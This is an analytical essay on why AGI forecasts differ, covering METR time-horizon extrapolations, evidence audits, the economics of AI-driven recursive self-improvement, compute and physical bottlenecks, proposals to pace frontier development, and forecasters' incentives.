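When a forecaster's date changes, it can be hard to tell whether they changed their mind or their definition. Between January and October, Hassabis moved the near end of his range about three years earlier and the far end about seven. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala gives Hassabis's October definition as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. If that no longer includes an athlete's physical skill, the definition explains some of the change. It probably doesn't explain most of it, since Tom's Guide reports that he had already moved to around 2030 in May and links his growing confidence to progress with AI agents.

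Marcus says he shares the definition Hassabis gave in January. Their forecasts were also compatible then, because "not this decade" fits 2031–2036. They now disagree about what AI will be able to do by 2029, and changing the definition would not resolve that disagreement.

Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, says the term "AGI" made sense when AI systems only played chess or Go, but means less now that they are already fairly general (quoted in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, relaying an article in The Guardian). This would explain how people can look at the same models and disagree about whether general AI is here.

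### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

Many of the early dates depend on a trend continuing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei attached this condition to his own forecast. People most often cite the trend in METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%. The model itself may take much less time.

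In spring 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos at "at least 16 hours". A working month is about 167 hours. Getting from one to the other takes

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

How long that takes depends on the doubling time. METR's January 2026 figures put it at 89 days for the period since 2024. Later estimates by Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute were about four months. Since 2019, the doubling time has been about seven months (207 days).

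The table also includes two harder targets. One is a month-long task at 80% success, for which the starting point is the 3 hours METR measured for the same model. The other is a deliberately absurd task that would take someone a forty-year career, or 80,000 hours.

| Doubling time | One-month task, 50% success | One-month task, 80% success | Forty-year task, 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 17 months | 3 years |
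| 4 months | 14 months | 23 months | 4 years |
| 207 days | 23 months | 39 months | 7 years |

Projected from March 2026, when METR tested the model, the 50% horizon reaches a working month between January 2027 and February 2028. Requiring 80% success adds 7 to 16 months. Even at the slowest rate, the horizon reaches the forty-year task in 2033. Someone who expects general AI in 2050 must therefore think that the trend will slow a great deal, or that success at METR's tasks is a poor guide to most intellectual work, because no doubling time on this list is long enough to produce that date.

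Both views are reasonable. METR's tasks have a clear goal and come with everything needed to attempt them, whereas an employee with a month of work also has to find out what the boss wants and whether a colleague has already tried it. A model that failed at half its month-long tasks would also need a lot of supervision, because someone would have to check which ones it had failed.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because few of its current tasks are that long. This has little effect on the projected dates, because a true starting point of 32 hours would move each date earlier by only one doubling, which is at most seven months. But it makes it much harder to tell whether the trend is bending, since the best models are now at the limit of what the tasks can reliably measure.

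The 80% horizon can still be measured and is a better check. Todd forecast that it would reach 6 hours by the end of 2026, and in October he thought that was on track. If it had doubled every four months, it would have grown from 3 hours in April to 12 hours by December. If Todd's forecast is right, the horizon will have grown more slowly than the recent estimates imply.

### An audit of the evidence for progress

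In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from public records and concluded that he couldn't do so without strong extra assumptions. Of the 62 AI systems he collected data on, only seven had both an estimate of the computing used in training and a METR 50% horizon. Most closed models had no compute figure, and none of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) had a METR result. Seven systems are far too few to show how much the horizon lengthens as computing increases.

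He also found that 52 of the 71 measurements in his records, or 73%, came from METR. That figure probably overstates the concentration, because he seems to have counted the 50% and 80% horizons separately for the 26 of his systems that METR had tested. Counting each system once would give 26 of 45, or 58%. He also chose systems partly to suit his planned analysis, and he warns that his sample is not a census. Still, much of his evidence comes from one organisation's tasks, and any fault in those tasks would affect all the results based on them.

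Costa's most useful finding is that the measured trend became steeper when METR changed its tasks, even for the same models. Seven systems had results on both the old and new tasks. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old tasks, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new ones. A doubling time of 120 days on the old tasks would therefore become about 100 days on the new ones. With only seven systems, the margin of error is wide. The new trend could be 2% to 39% steeper than the old one, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems.

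Uncertainty about the growth rate makes it hard to predict an exact month, but it can't explain disagreements of decades. Even a 39% error in the rate would change a five-year wait by only about two years.

### Does AI research feed on itself?

These calculations all use a constant doubling time. Progress could speed up if AI does much of AI research, because better models would help build even better ones. Whether this recursive self-improvement happens could easily change the date of general AI by decades. If general AI needs thirty more years of progress at today's pace, a tenfold speedup would cut the wait to three years.

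Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when the process would keep accelerating by itself, with no more human researchers and no more chips. They combine two effects. First, discoveries change how hard the next one is to find, and in most industries they make it harder. Second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The condition is

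a + (b × c) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%:

- a is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new discoveries.
- b is the effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities.
- c is the effect of AI's abilities on the rate of new discoveries.

With the invented values a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the total a + bc is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. When algorithms become 10% more efficient, the yearly improvement grows by only about 8%, so efficiency rises by a smaller percentage each year. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, c would be 1.6 and the total would be 1.2, so efficiency would rise by a larger percentage each year.

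To compare this condition with real data, Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that the condition requires each extra point to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and roughly estimated the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at 9% per point. Over ten points, gains of 9% compound to make research 2.4 times as productive, while gains of 15% make it 4 times as productive.

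So as of September 2026 the loop existed but wasn't strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation "back-of-the-envelope", and it relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. They also say the gain has been increasing, so an average over the whole period would be too low for the newest models. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

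The companies' own figures look more dramatic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. According to ratings by Anthropic's own models, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. OpenAI says practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google says almost all of its work that involves writing code does.

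If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast, not five times. Besides writing code, someone has to decide what to try and wait for the experiment to finish. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails at some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Chan and colleagues are more worried about what happens after full automation. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research effort in three areas of AI research. A value above 1 means that a growing AI workforce more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. They calculate that if returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% is about today's partial automation, so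 the two findings don't conflict.

The paper has more than twenty authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so some of them have seen unpublished data but also have a stake in the answer. They describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed, and agree that the gains haven't yet reached the threshold.

Amodei's later statements suggest that the loop is getting stronger, but they don't measure it. In January he wrote, in a passage that Glenn Lockwood quotes, that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building its successor by itself. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he thought self-improvement was "starting to happen" but was not yet fully autonomous. In November he was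 still proposing ways to prevent fully autonomous self-improvement, so he evidently didn't think it had arrived.

Even a strong loop might not lead straight to general AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising a training program, from the broad ones that most jobs need. AI could become superhuman at the narrow abilities while improving slowly at the broad ones. XCON is a reason to be careful about assuming that success at one kind of work predicts success at others.

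### Chips, experiments and the physical world

People who expect a long wait often accept that AI will automate much of AI research but think something else, most obviously chips, will hold it back. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of them. But they would all share the same chips for their experiments, so having more of them might produce more ideas without any more capacity to test them.

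How serious this is depends on whether small experiments are enough. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if each test has to grow in step with the largest models. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, as they did with the scaling laws, an explosion may be possible. Past progress doesn't settle the question. The computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year, but researchers had more and more chips to experiment with throughout that period.

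Adding chips is slow because factories and data centres take years to build, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit the supply. Training time can also limit progress. A large training run can last three months or more, so a company that needed a new run for every generation of models could produce at most four generations a year, however capable its AI researchers were. Developers can partly avoid this limit by improving an existing model with further training.

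Physical work is probably the bottleneck that adds the most years, at least for definitions of general AI that include it. A program can test a change to its own code in seconds, but experiments with cell cultures or robots can't run faster than the physical processes involved. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian in January 2026 that the "enormous inertia" of the real world would delay complete social change, according to a Romanian-language report by Antena 3. That is a good argument about when AI will transform society, but a weaker one about when general AI will first exist, which could be years before most firms use it.

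### Deliberate delay

Governments and companies could also slow AI down on purpose. Amodei called for this in September, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope of gaining "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he offered to have Anthropic wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

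Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait for each new generation of Claude is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations might be enough to reach the dangerous stage. The six waits would total 84 days, and Anthropic's researchers could keep using the previous model during each one. Amodei does describe the wait as an experiment and a "first small step".

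A longer pause would need governments to act, and they don't seem keen. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Governments' positions could change quickly after a serious accident. A forecaster who allows for a long international pause should give a later date than one who assumes no major disruption, as AI Impacts' respondents did when forecasting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

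### Past failures and present incentives

Forecasters also differ in how much weight they give to past disappointments. Suppose one remembers Simon, Lenat and the Lisp machines, and starts with a 10% chance that current methods will produce general AI by 2035. Another pays more attention to recent trends and starts with 50%. Both then see results that they consider three times as likely if the methods will succeed as if they will fail. The first forecaster's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a 25% chance, and the second's rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, but they end up 50 percentage points apart because they started with different estimates.

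More evidence would eventually bring the two forecasters' estimates together. A second set of results as strong as the first would take them to 50% and 90%, and a third to 75% and 96%. But in practice they may not agree on how strong a result is. A proof of a famous theorem might seem to one of them like a big step towards general AI, and to the other like a narrow success, similar to Deep Blue beating Kasparov.

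Some pessimistic forecasts have failed too. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, according to Todd, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later, Todd reports, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, although nobody has formally validated the result yet. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. Anyone who gives weight to the failed forecasts of the 1960s should also give some to these pessimistic ones, which are more recent and concern the kind of system now in use.

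Incentives are a reason to be careful with almost everyone's statements. A near date for general AI makes a company more attractive to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Alberto notes that some readers took the essay for marketing. Amodei's argument that the company should slow down is an odd way to attract investors, but he also describes the product as extraordinarily powerful. Hassabis had a different motive. According to Tom's Guide, he acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

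Sceptics have incentives too. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting neural networks, and Yann LeCun's company is trying to develop an alternative. Academics may prefer to err on the side of caution, because people remember a silly prediction of success longer than one of failure.

A forecast can be right even if a motive explains why somebody made it. Todd scored company leaders' forecasts as only slightly too optimistic, which is a reason to discount their short-term dates somewhat but not to ignore them.

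### What evidence could settle

No experiment can show whether "general AI" should mean minimal AGI or HLMI. Forecasters can only say which one they mean, and naming the required abilities leaves much less to dispute.

METR or another group could test the extrapolation within a year or two, but it would need longer tasks and enough systems that have taken both the old and new tests to show how the two scales compare. If AI still fails at more than half of month-long software tasks at the end of 2028, even the slowest projection in the table will have been too fast. Success would confirm the trend in software, but sceptics could still question whether it extends to work with less clear goals. Tests lasting months in ordinary jobs would provide better evidence on that question.

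The companies already have much of the evidence about the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and different uses of chips, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports. These figures would show whether the gain per point has passed 15%, and whether a shortage of chips for experiments is cancelling it out. A modest amount of data may change the forecast dates more in this disagreement than in any other.

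Hassabis has proposed testing an AI's originality by giving it only the knowledge available up to 1901 and seeing whether it could make Einstein's discoveries of 1905, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). Sceptics would find success very hard to explain away, provided that no later writing had leaked into the training data. Failure would be less informative, because there is far less text from before 1901 than today's models train on.

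Long-term bottlenecks are harder to test in advance. A company can measure today's chip shortage, but nobody can measure a future government's political decisions or be sure which task will be the last that AI can't do.
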